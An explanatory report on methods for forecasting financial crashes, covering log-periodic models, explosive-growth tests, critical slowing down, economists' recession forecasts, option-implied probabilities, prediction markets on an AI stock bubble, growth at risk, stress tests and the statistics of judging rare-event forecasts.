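Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong shares between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fitted values within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had given, though the formula could have predicted the large fall of 2008. They also noticed that some published curves sloped downwards at times. The theory doesn't allow this, because the expected price rises in proportion to the hazard rate, which is never negative. Sornette and colleagues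 accepted the point and suggested that only some bubbles follow the theory, which keeps the curve for the others but without the theory to explain it.

A newer version adds the tone and amount of news coverage. In *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025) report that trading on it would have earned 34 percent a year on American shares from 2018 to 2024. However, they used the log-periodic formula to help label the bubbles in their training data, so if the formula labels a sound boom as a bubble, the model learns to do the same. Profits on past data also don't show that the model can date crashes.

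### Tests for explosive growth

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a more modest method in 2015. They test whether a price has been growing explosively, without trying to predict when the growth will stop. The test is based on the equation

y(t) = μ + ρ × y(t − 1) + ε(t)

where y is the price, or its ratio to dividends, and ε is a random shock. If ρ is 1, y follows a random walk, in which shocks neither fade nor grow. If ρ is greater than 1, each departure feeds on itself.

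A computer estimates ρ over a period ending on the date being tested, subtracts 1, and divides the difference by the estimate's standard error. It repeats this for every possible starting date and keeps the largest result, because the collapse of an earlier bubble can hide a new one if the test uses only one long period. Researchers date the start of a bubble to the first day the result exceeds a threshold, and its end to the day the result drops back below. They set the threshold by simulating random walks, usually so that only 5 percent of them would exceed it on a given date.

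When a price has no bubble, the test still gives a false signal 5 percent of the time, or in 12 months on average over 20 years of monthly data. If, for example, bubbles were present in a tenth of all months and the test detected them in 80 percent of those months, 64 percent of its signals would be right. Phillips, Shi and Yu reduce the number of false signals by ignoring signals that last only a few months.

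The test is more likely to miss bubbles that are small or grow slowly. If overpricing grows by 4 percent a month and is 10 percent of an asset's fundamental value, it will add only 0.4 percent of that value to the price next month. Share indices often move by 4 percent in a month anyway, so the test can hardly detect the bubble. When the price is double the fundamental value, overpricing adds 4 percent of the fundamental value in the next month and is much easier to detect.

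The test gives the same result for two assets whose prices have grown identically so far, even if one will crash tomorrow and the other in five years. It has no equivalent of tc, and it can date the end of a bubble only after the explosive growth has stopped. When Bianchetti and colleagues applied it to Bitcoin, it dated the start of the bubble to May 2017 and still indicated a bubble on 16 January 2018, the last day of their data. By then Bitcoin had fallen about 40 percent from its mid-December peak. A second version of the test indicated a bubble only from March to early May 2017, before most of the rise.

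In their own study of American shares, Phillips, Shi and Yu dated the dot-com bubble from late 1995 to the summer of 2001. Those dates are reasonable for a historian but less useful to an investor, because the signal came more than four years before the peak and ended more than a year after it. Cao and colleagues cite the same study as showing that a warning typically comes two or three months before a collapse, but the dot-com dates show that nobody can rely on that interval.

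The test also can't show why a price grew explosively. Using the ratio of prices to dividends helps to rule out a boom in the companies' earnings as the cause, but this ratio can't be used for assets such as Bitcoin, which pay no dividends.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

*Critical slowing down* is an idea from the study of lakes, climates and other systems that can change abruptly. A system far from a tipping point recovers quickly from small disturbances, and one close to it recovers slowly. If x is the distance from the normal level, a simple description is

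x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + ε(t)

where φ here stands for persistence, the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. If the shocks ε have variance σ², the variance of x is σ² / (1 − φ²).

| Persistence φ | Share of a disturbance left after five periods | Variance of x, if σ² is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 percent | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 17 percent | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 59 percent | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 77 percent | 10.3 |

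As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. But it would also quadruple if the shocks doubled in size and φ stayed the same. Researchers therefore also look for a rise in *autocorrelation*, which means that each value has become more similar to the one before it. They remove the trend from the price, calculate both measures over a moving window, and check whether they rise before a crash.

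In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and co-authors looked for warning signs before major crashes in three American and two European share indices over about a century. Variance rose before the crashes, but they found no critical slowing down, the increasingly slow recovery from small shocks expected near a tipping point. They concluded that growing shocks can push a market into a crash even when it is far from a tipping point, and warned that rising variance may give false alarms.

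Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang were somewhat more positive in 2019. They found some evidence of slowing down before October 1987 but mixed results for later crises. Their conclusion is still close to that of the earlier study, because a signal that appears before one crash and only sometimes before others is of little use to a forecaster. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, describes the two studies' verdicts as compatible.

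The rising variance that Guttal reports is also hard to reconcile with the stable or falling volatility that Sornette describes. Different crashes may have different precursors, but an analyst who accepts both as warnings could find one in almost any market.

### Three recent studies

Researchers have since applied related ideas to much more detailed data. The table shows how far three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested their warnings.

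| Study | Events | Test on events not used to find the signal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Seuma | 7 sell-offs in Bitcoin futures | Yes, and the first pattern failed | About 5 percent of ordinary periods, for a signal that catches 4 of 6 sell-offs |
| Ito and colleagues | 5 turbulent days in Tokyo | Yes, but only one test used earlier days alone | Not measurable without an alarm threshold |
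| Neela | 3 crises | No, only later days of the same crisis | Practically every calm case |

Garcia Seuma studied Bitcoin contracts that traders can buy with large amounts of borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically closes positions bought with borrowed money, which can push the price down further and force more closures. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on China, exchanges closed over $19 billion of positions in crypto contracts within hours.

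Before that sell-off, autocorrelation had risen in measures of borrowing and orders but hardly at all in prices. Of the 39 combinations of settings that Garcia Seuma tried, 29 showed a rise in orders and only 4 showed one in prices. This suggested looking for warnings in borrowing and orders, but the result for orders was not repeated before the sell-off of August 2024, when autocorrelation rose in orders under just one combination and in prices under 28.

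No measure gave a consistent warning across all seven events. Autocorrelation in prices rose before five of them and was largely absent before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that slowing down appears only when trouble builds up over hours or days, but stresses that seven events are too few to test this. A worthless signal that appears before half of all dates has a 23 percent chance of appearing before at least five of seven crashes. With five such independent signals, the chance that at least one does so is 72 percent.

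One pattern held up better. The balance between buyers and sellers became less variable before all six sell-offs with usable data, the opposite of what the theory of slowing down predicts. Garcia Seuma compared this with 300 ordinary periods and found that before four of the six sell-offs, variability fell more than in at least 95 percent of the ordinary periods. An alarm set at that level and checked daily from 2022 to 2025 would have given four correct warnings and false alarms on roughly 73 days.

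*Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (Ito, Hasada and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymous order records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange to follow 186 groups of traders. The researchers picked the five days in 2020 when volatility jumped most. To test each day, they found the traders whose activity had become more variable before the other four days, then checked whether those traders' activity had also become more variable before the day being tested.

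The signal rose clearly before 8 January and 28 August but was hard to read in March, when two of the five days were close together. However, for the January test the researchers used traders they had selected with later data, from February to August. Only the August test relied entirely on earlier days, so the study contains one successful forward test. The January signal may also reflect preparations for a scheduled settlement of futures and options two days later. Ito and colleagues say that a practical system still needs an alarm threshold and a better idea of the delay between signal and turmoil.

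In *Systemic Risk Radar*, Neela (2025) linked shares and funds whose prices had moved together over the past week, and trained a neural network to recognise the patterns of links that came before large losses. The paper covers the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the Covid-19 crash of 2020. For each one, Neela trained the model on the first 80 percent of the period and tested it on the rest, so the model was never tested on a new crisis.

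A standard score for such models is the chance that they rate a random case before a crash as riskier than a random calm one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The network model scored 0.41 for the dot-com period. For 2008 it scored 0.25, while simple logistic regression scored 0.74. The network model caught every crash case, but its other results show that it predicted a crash almost every time. In the 2020 test period, every case came before a large loss, so there were no calm cases to compare and the model's reported score of zero is meaningless.

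## What economists, market prices and stress tests can tell in advance

Most professional forecasters predict next year's growth from data on output, jobs, lending and business surveys, rather than from patterns in share prices. They have published these forecasts in dozens of countries for decades, so their record is easy to check.

### The record of professional forecasters

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. This happened 153 times, or in about 12 percent of cases. The table shows how the average private forecast did.

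| Date of the forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 |

In April of the year before, forecasters expected output to fall in only five of the 153 cases, none of them before the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009. The International Monetary Fund missed 147. Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting reviewed the IMF's forecasts back to 1988 and told BNN Bloomberg (2019) that the fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

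Part of this failure comes from publishing a single number. Suppose there is an 88 percent chance that an economy will grow by 4 percent and a 12 percent chance that it will shrink by 3 percent. The average is growth of about 3 percent, which is what forecasters typically predicted the year before a recession. They may have known that a recession was possible but had no way to show it in a single number. But that doesn't explain the 69 recessions their forecasts still missed in April of the recession year.

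An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may also lack incentives, since a wrong call can hurt their reputation more than a right one helps it. They lean towards lack of information as the explanation, because forecasters missed strong booms in much the same way, even though predicting good news doesn't put their reputation at risk.

Officials at the Federal Reserve made the same mistake in 2007. In July most expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 to 2.75 percent during 2008, but it shrank by more than 2 percent. Noahpinion's *Why can't economists predict financial crises?* describes records of the 2007 meetings in which officials, including Ben Bernanke and his successor Janet Yellen, expected a soft landing. Bernanke said in 2015 that they had not foreseen a run on the financial system.

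Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, did describe such a run in advance. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that bonuses were encouraging fund managers to copy one another and to take risks that seldom caused losses but could cause ruinous ones. He warned that banks might stop trusting one another and that the market in which they lend to each other could freeze. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called his premise "slightly Luddite". The interbank market froze in August 2007.

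Rajan diagnosed the problem very well, but he gave no date. He described the chance of a catastrophe as greater than before but still small, so he could not have been proved wrong if no crisis had come. His warning was useful to regulators who could have changed how banks were run, but investors could not have used it to decide when to sell. American shares rose by roughly 30 percent between his speech and their peak in October 2007.

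### What option prices imply

Investors can buy insurance against a crash, and its price implies a probability that the crash will happen. A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a given date. Suppose a share costs $100, a one-year put with a strike of $60 costs $1.50, and one with a strike of $59 costs $1.41. An investor who buys the first put and sells the second pays a net 9 cents. She gets $1 if the share ends the year below $59 and nothing if it ends above $60. Ignoring interest, a price of 9 cents for a $1 payout after a crash implies that the chance of a crash is about 9 percent.

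That figure is usually too high, because a dollar is worth more to people after a crash, when they have lost money and perhaps their jobs. If the true chance is p, and investors value a dollar after a crash k times as much as a dollar at other times, then

implied chance = k × p / (1 − p + k × p)

An implied chance of 9 percent means a true chance of less than 5 percent if k is 2, and about 6 percent if k is 1.5. Nobody can observe k directly, and it probably rises when people are frightened. A jump in the implied chance may therefore mean that investors think a crash is more likely, or only that they are willing to pay more for protection.

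*Probability of Nvidia Stock Falling Below $100 in 2026*, an analysis posted by todsacerdoti, put the chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $100 on any day of 2026 at 10 percent. The shares cost about $184 at the time. A trader can derive a similar figure from *implied volatility*, the size of price movements that would justify current option prices. If implied volatility is 40 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent, the standard option-pricing model gives about a 14 percent chance of such a close. At a volatility of 35 percent the chance is 8 percent, and at 45 percent it is 20 percent. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to implied volatility, which changes from week to week. The model also assumes that prices move without sudden jumps, which is least true in a crash.

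David Bates studied options on American share futures and found that protection against a large fall had been unusually expensive for much of the year before the October 1987 crash. But he found no strong fear of a crash in the two months before it happened.

### Bets on an AI crash

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 6 cents implies a chance of about 6 percent. The event has to be defined in writing, which is hard to do for a bubble. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* opened in November 2025 and pays out if at least three of these six things happen within 90 days of its deadline:

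- Nvidia's shares close 50 percent below their record.
- A fund that tracks semiconductor shares closes 40 percent below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company buys OpenAI.
- The rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, falls to $1 or less for five days in a row.
- Shares in TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro close 50 percent below their record.

This test is demanding because shares in Nvidia and one of the other suppliers could halve without a payout if the semiconductor fund fell a little less. It is also odd to include an acquisition of OpenAI among the conditions, since a rich buyer might acquire the company during a boom.

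Deadlines at the end of 2025 and in March 2026 passed without a downturn. The market-implied chance of one by the end of 2026 was 21.2 percent on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, and had fallen to 6 percent by 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

The price fell from 21 to 6 percent mostly because less time was left, and traders had not become much more confident. In June, with 211 days left, a 21.2 percent chance implied a hazard rate of about 3.4 percent a month. At the same rate, the price in October, with 82 days left, would have been almost 9 percent. AI shares dropped sharply a month later, and by late November Nvidia was about 48 percent below its peak, just short of meeting one of the conditions. That doesn't prove the traders wrong, since events with a 6 percent chance sometimes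 happen, and three conditions had to be met.

The odds also depend heavily on the wording. *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, stood at 25 percent. It requires only a sustained 20 percent fall in seven large technology shares, or a 15 percent fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that major news outlets blame on an AI bubble. *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before 2026?* (Dumbledores_Army, 2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered the same seven companies. In November 2025, with a few weeks left, its 80 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance.

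In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus define a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is one. The odds imply a 5 / (5 + 25), or about 17 percent, chance of a crash.

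OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's total revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion. Remmelt will almost certainly lose the bet, and would probably have lost even if AI shares had fallen by half. The revenue thresholds kept the bettors from arguing about short-lived changes in market sentiment, but they made the bet a poor measure of whether share prices would crash.

### Forecasting the bad tail of growth

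Economists can avoid the weakness of single-number forecasts by predicting a range. The low end of that range can be measured by *growth at risk*, the growth rate that an economy has a 5 percent chance of falling below. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) estimated it for the United States from current growth and an index of financial conditions, which combines measures such as borrowing costs, market volatility and leverage.

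They used *quantile regression*. An ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of the data. To fit a line with only about 5 percent of outcomes below it, quantile regression counts each outcome's distance below the line 19 times as heavily as an equal distance above it, which pushes the line down.

When financial conditions tightened, expected growth fell and uncertainty about it rose, so the bottom of the range of likely outcomes dropped a great deal while the top hardly moved. Suppose growth follows a bell curve and, in calm conditions, averages 3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Then 90 percent of outcomes lie between about 0.5 and 5.5 percent. If tighter conditions lower the average to 1.5 percent and raise the standard deviation to 2.4, the range becomes about −2.4 to 5.4 percent. A forecaster who published only the averages would show a modest slowdown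 but not the danger of a deep recession.

Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018) reported that the growth-at-risk method would have given well-calibrated forecasts in real time over the previous two decades. The IMF adopted the method, and in October 2025 it cited its growth-at-risk measures in judging that risks to global financial stability were still elevated.

In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested how much financial data added to growth forecasts for 13 rich countries when their models also had the monthly economic data, such as business surveys, that forecasters already use. Financial conditions and these other indicators tend to worsen together, so an index of financial conditions can seem to predict a recession that the surveys also show. After allowing for this overlap, the economists found that financial variables added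 very little. The models could estimate average growth reasonably well, but not how the width or lopsidedness of the range of possible growth rates changed over time.

They also ran their models on the first months of 2020. The model with financial data was quicker to show that growth was heading down as Covid-19 spread, but no model came close to predicting how far it would fall. They interpret this to mean that market prices don't predict when a recession will start, and reflect the risk only once investors see it.

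This is a strong objection to using growth at risk as an early warning. It doesn't contradict the finding that fast growth in debt and asset prices raises the odds of a banking crisis over several years, because Plagborg-Møller and colleagues forecast economic growth, mostly up to a year ahead. They add that regulators should still limit financial fragility, which probably makes recessions worse.

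### Stress tests

Regulators can prepare for a crash without predicting one. In a *stress test*, they assume a disaster, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and calculate how much capital each bank would have left. The result is conditional on the assumed disaster, so it requires neither a date nor a probability. In the IMF's adverse scenario in October 2026, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets fell below the regulatory limits on capital, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. Supervisors can respond by asking those banks to raise capital.

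Stress tests estimate losses only for the scenarios they assume, which may differ from what happens. Before March 2023, the Federal Reserve had mostly tested banks against a severe recession in which interest rates fall. In its 2022 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent while short-term rates stayed near zero. Silicon Valley Bank failed that month, after rates had risen.

A stress test that uses the wrong scenario can make a bank's main weakness look like a strength. For example, a bank might have capital of 8 and own 50 of bonds that lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. In a recession that costs it 4 on its loans and lowers rates by 2 points, its bonds gain about 6 and its capital rises to 10. If rates instead rise by 2 points, its bonds lose 6 and its capital falls to 2, even if no loans go bad.

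Silicon Valley Bank had not taken the Fed's stress test. It had grown so fast that its first test wasn't due until 2024 under rules the Fed had relaxed in 2019. Accounting rules also hid part of the damage, because a bank doesn't have to deduct from its capital the losses on bonds it plans to hold until they are repaid. At the end of 2022 these losses came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire capital. The Fed's tests measured whether a bank would have enough capital after two years of recession, but Silicon Valley Bank lost a large part of its deposits in a day.

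European regulators had a similar failure in July 2011, when the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed their stress test. It needed a government rescue three months later. The test largely left out the losses banks would suffer if a euro-area government defaulted, which was what lenders feared most that summer.

Regulators can reduce the problem by testing against several different disasters, including ones that seem unlikely. The IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* warns policymakers not to judge risk by recent market performance alone, although markets had coped well with the war in the Middle East up to then. It advises them to examine how leverage and other vulnerabilities could amplify a shock.

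### Why skill is hard to prove

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a financial crisis in her country at 1.4 percent a month, roughly the risk in the red zone, and another puts it at 0.2 percent, the risk in normal times. Suppose also that the first is right, but an observer doesn't know it. The observer can start with even odds on the two forecasters and update those odds each month.

A month without a crisis has a probability of 98.6 percent according to the first forecaster and 99.8 percent according to the second. It therefore multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.986 / 0.998, or 0.988. A crisis multiplies them by 1.4 / 0.2, or 7. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average gain per month is

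0.014 × ln 7 + 0.986 × ln 0.988 = 0.0153

The natural logarithm of 20, for odds of 20 to 1, is about 3. Dividing 3 by 0.0153 gives 196 months, or about 16 years. The real average is somewhat longer, because only a crisis pushes the odds past 20, and it usually pushes them well past it.

Even if her estimate is exactly right, there is also an 18 percent chance of ten years without a crisis, and by then the odds would be more than 4 to 1 against her. No country is likely to stay in the red zone that long anyway.

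Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

| Monthly forecast | Score without a crisis | Score with a crisis | Average, if the true chance is 1.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 0.000004 | 0.996 | 0.01395 |
| 1.4 percent | 0.000196 | 0.972 | 0.01380 |

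The better forecaster has the worse Brier score in 986 months out of 1,000. Her long-run average is only about 1 percent lower than her rival's, and the expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after more than a century of monthly forecasts. The Brier score works well for events such as rain, which are common enough to provide hundreds of tests a year, but for rare events it hardly distinguishes a forecaster who sees the danger from one who always predicts calm.

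In Sufi and Taylor's data, no financial crisis began in a rich country between 1946 and 1972. A forecaster who put the risk at its long-run average of 4 percent a year throughout that period would have been less accurate than one who put it at zero. Stulz (2023) points out in *Crisis Risk and Risk Management* that the United States had only two financial crises between the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic.

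Researchers therefore pool data from many countries. If 16 countries were independent and equally at risk, each year of data from them would provide as much evidence as 16 years from one country. But crises hit many countries at around the same time, so the gain is much smaller. Stulz adds that pooling assumes the same conditions always carry the same risk, and that past data can't be used to estimate the odds of a kind of crisis that has never happened.

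### Warnings that change the outcome

A financial warning can prevent the crisis it predicts, which makes it look like a false alarm. Suppose 100 countries enter the red zone and 40 of them would have a crisis if nobody acted. If officials heed the warnings and prevent half of these crises, only 20 happen. The apparent rate of false alarms rises from 60 to 80 percent, even though the warnings were just as accurate and helped prevent 20 crises. Anyone who judges the warnings only by how many crises follow might start ignoring them.

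A warning can also cause the crisis. On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that the British mortgage lender Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches the next morning, and the run ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors rushed to withdraw their money after it announced a plan to raise capital.

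In May 2009, the Federal Reserve announced that 10 of the 19 largest American banks would need a total of about $75 billion more capital to withstand a deeper recession. The announcement didn't start a run. The government had promised to supply whatever capital the banks couldn't raise from investors, and most of them soon raised it privately. Disclosing a bank's capital shortfall seems to be much less dangerous when funding to cover it is already guaranteed.

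Officials who lack that money have a reason to sound calmer than they are. This makes their public forecasts harder to interpret, since a central bank may publish similar statements whether or not it expects a panic.

### What a usable forecast states

People can check or act on a forecast of a crash only if it states the event, threshold, period, probability and how many false alarms to expect. Rajan's warning specified the event. Polymarket's contract has an event, thresholds, a deadline and a probability, but a single contract can't show how often such prices are wrong. A stress test deliberately leaves out the probability.

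The record of past industry booms is good enough to support a specific forecast. For an industry whose shares have just doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, a forecaster could write: "There is about a 50 percent chance that these shares will fall by at least 40 percent at some point in the next two years. The usual chance is 14 percent. About half of my warnings will be false alarms." She should also give the start date of the two years and decide in advance whether a second warning about the same industry counts as a new forecast. If her first two warnings fail, that is only weak evidence against her method, because it would happen a quarter of the time even if her estimate were right.
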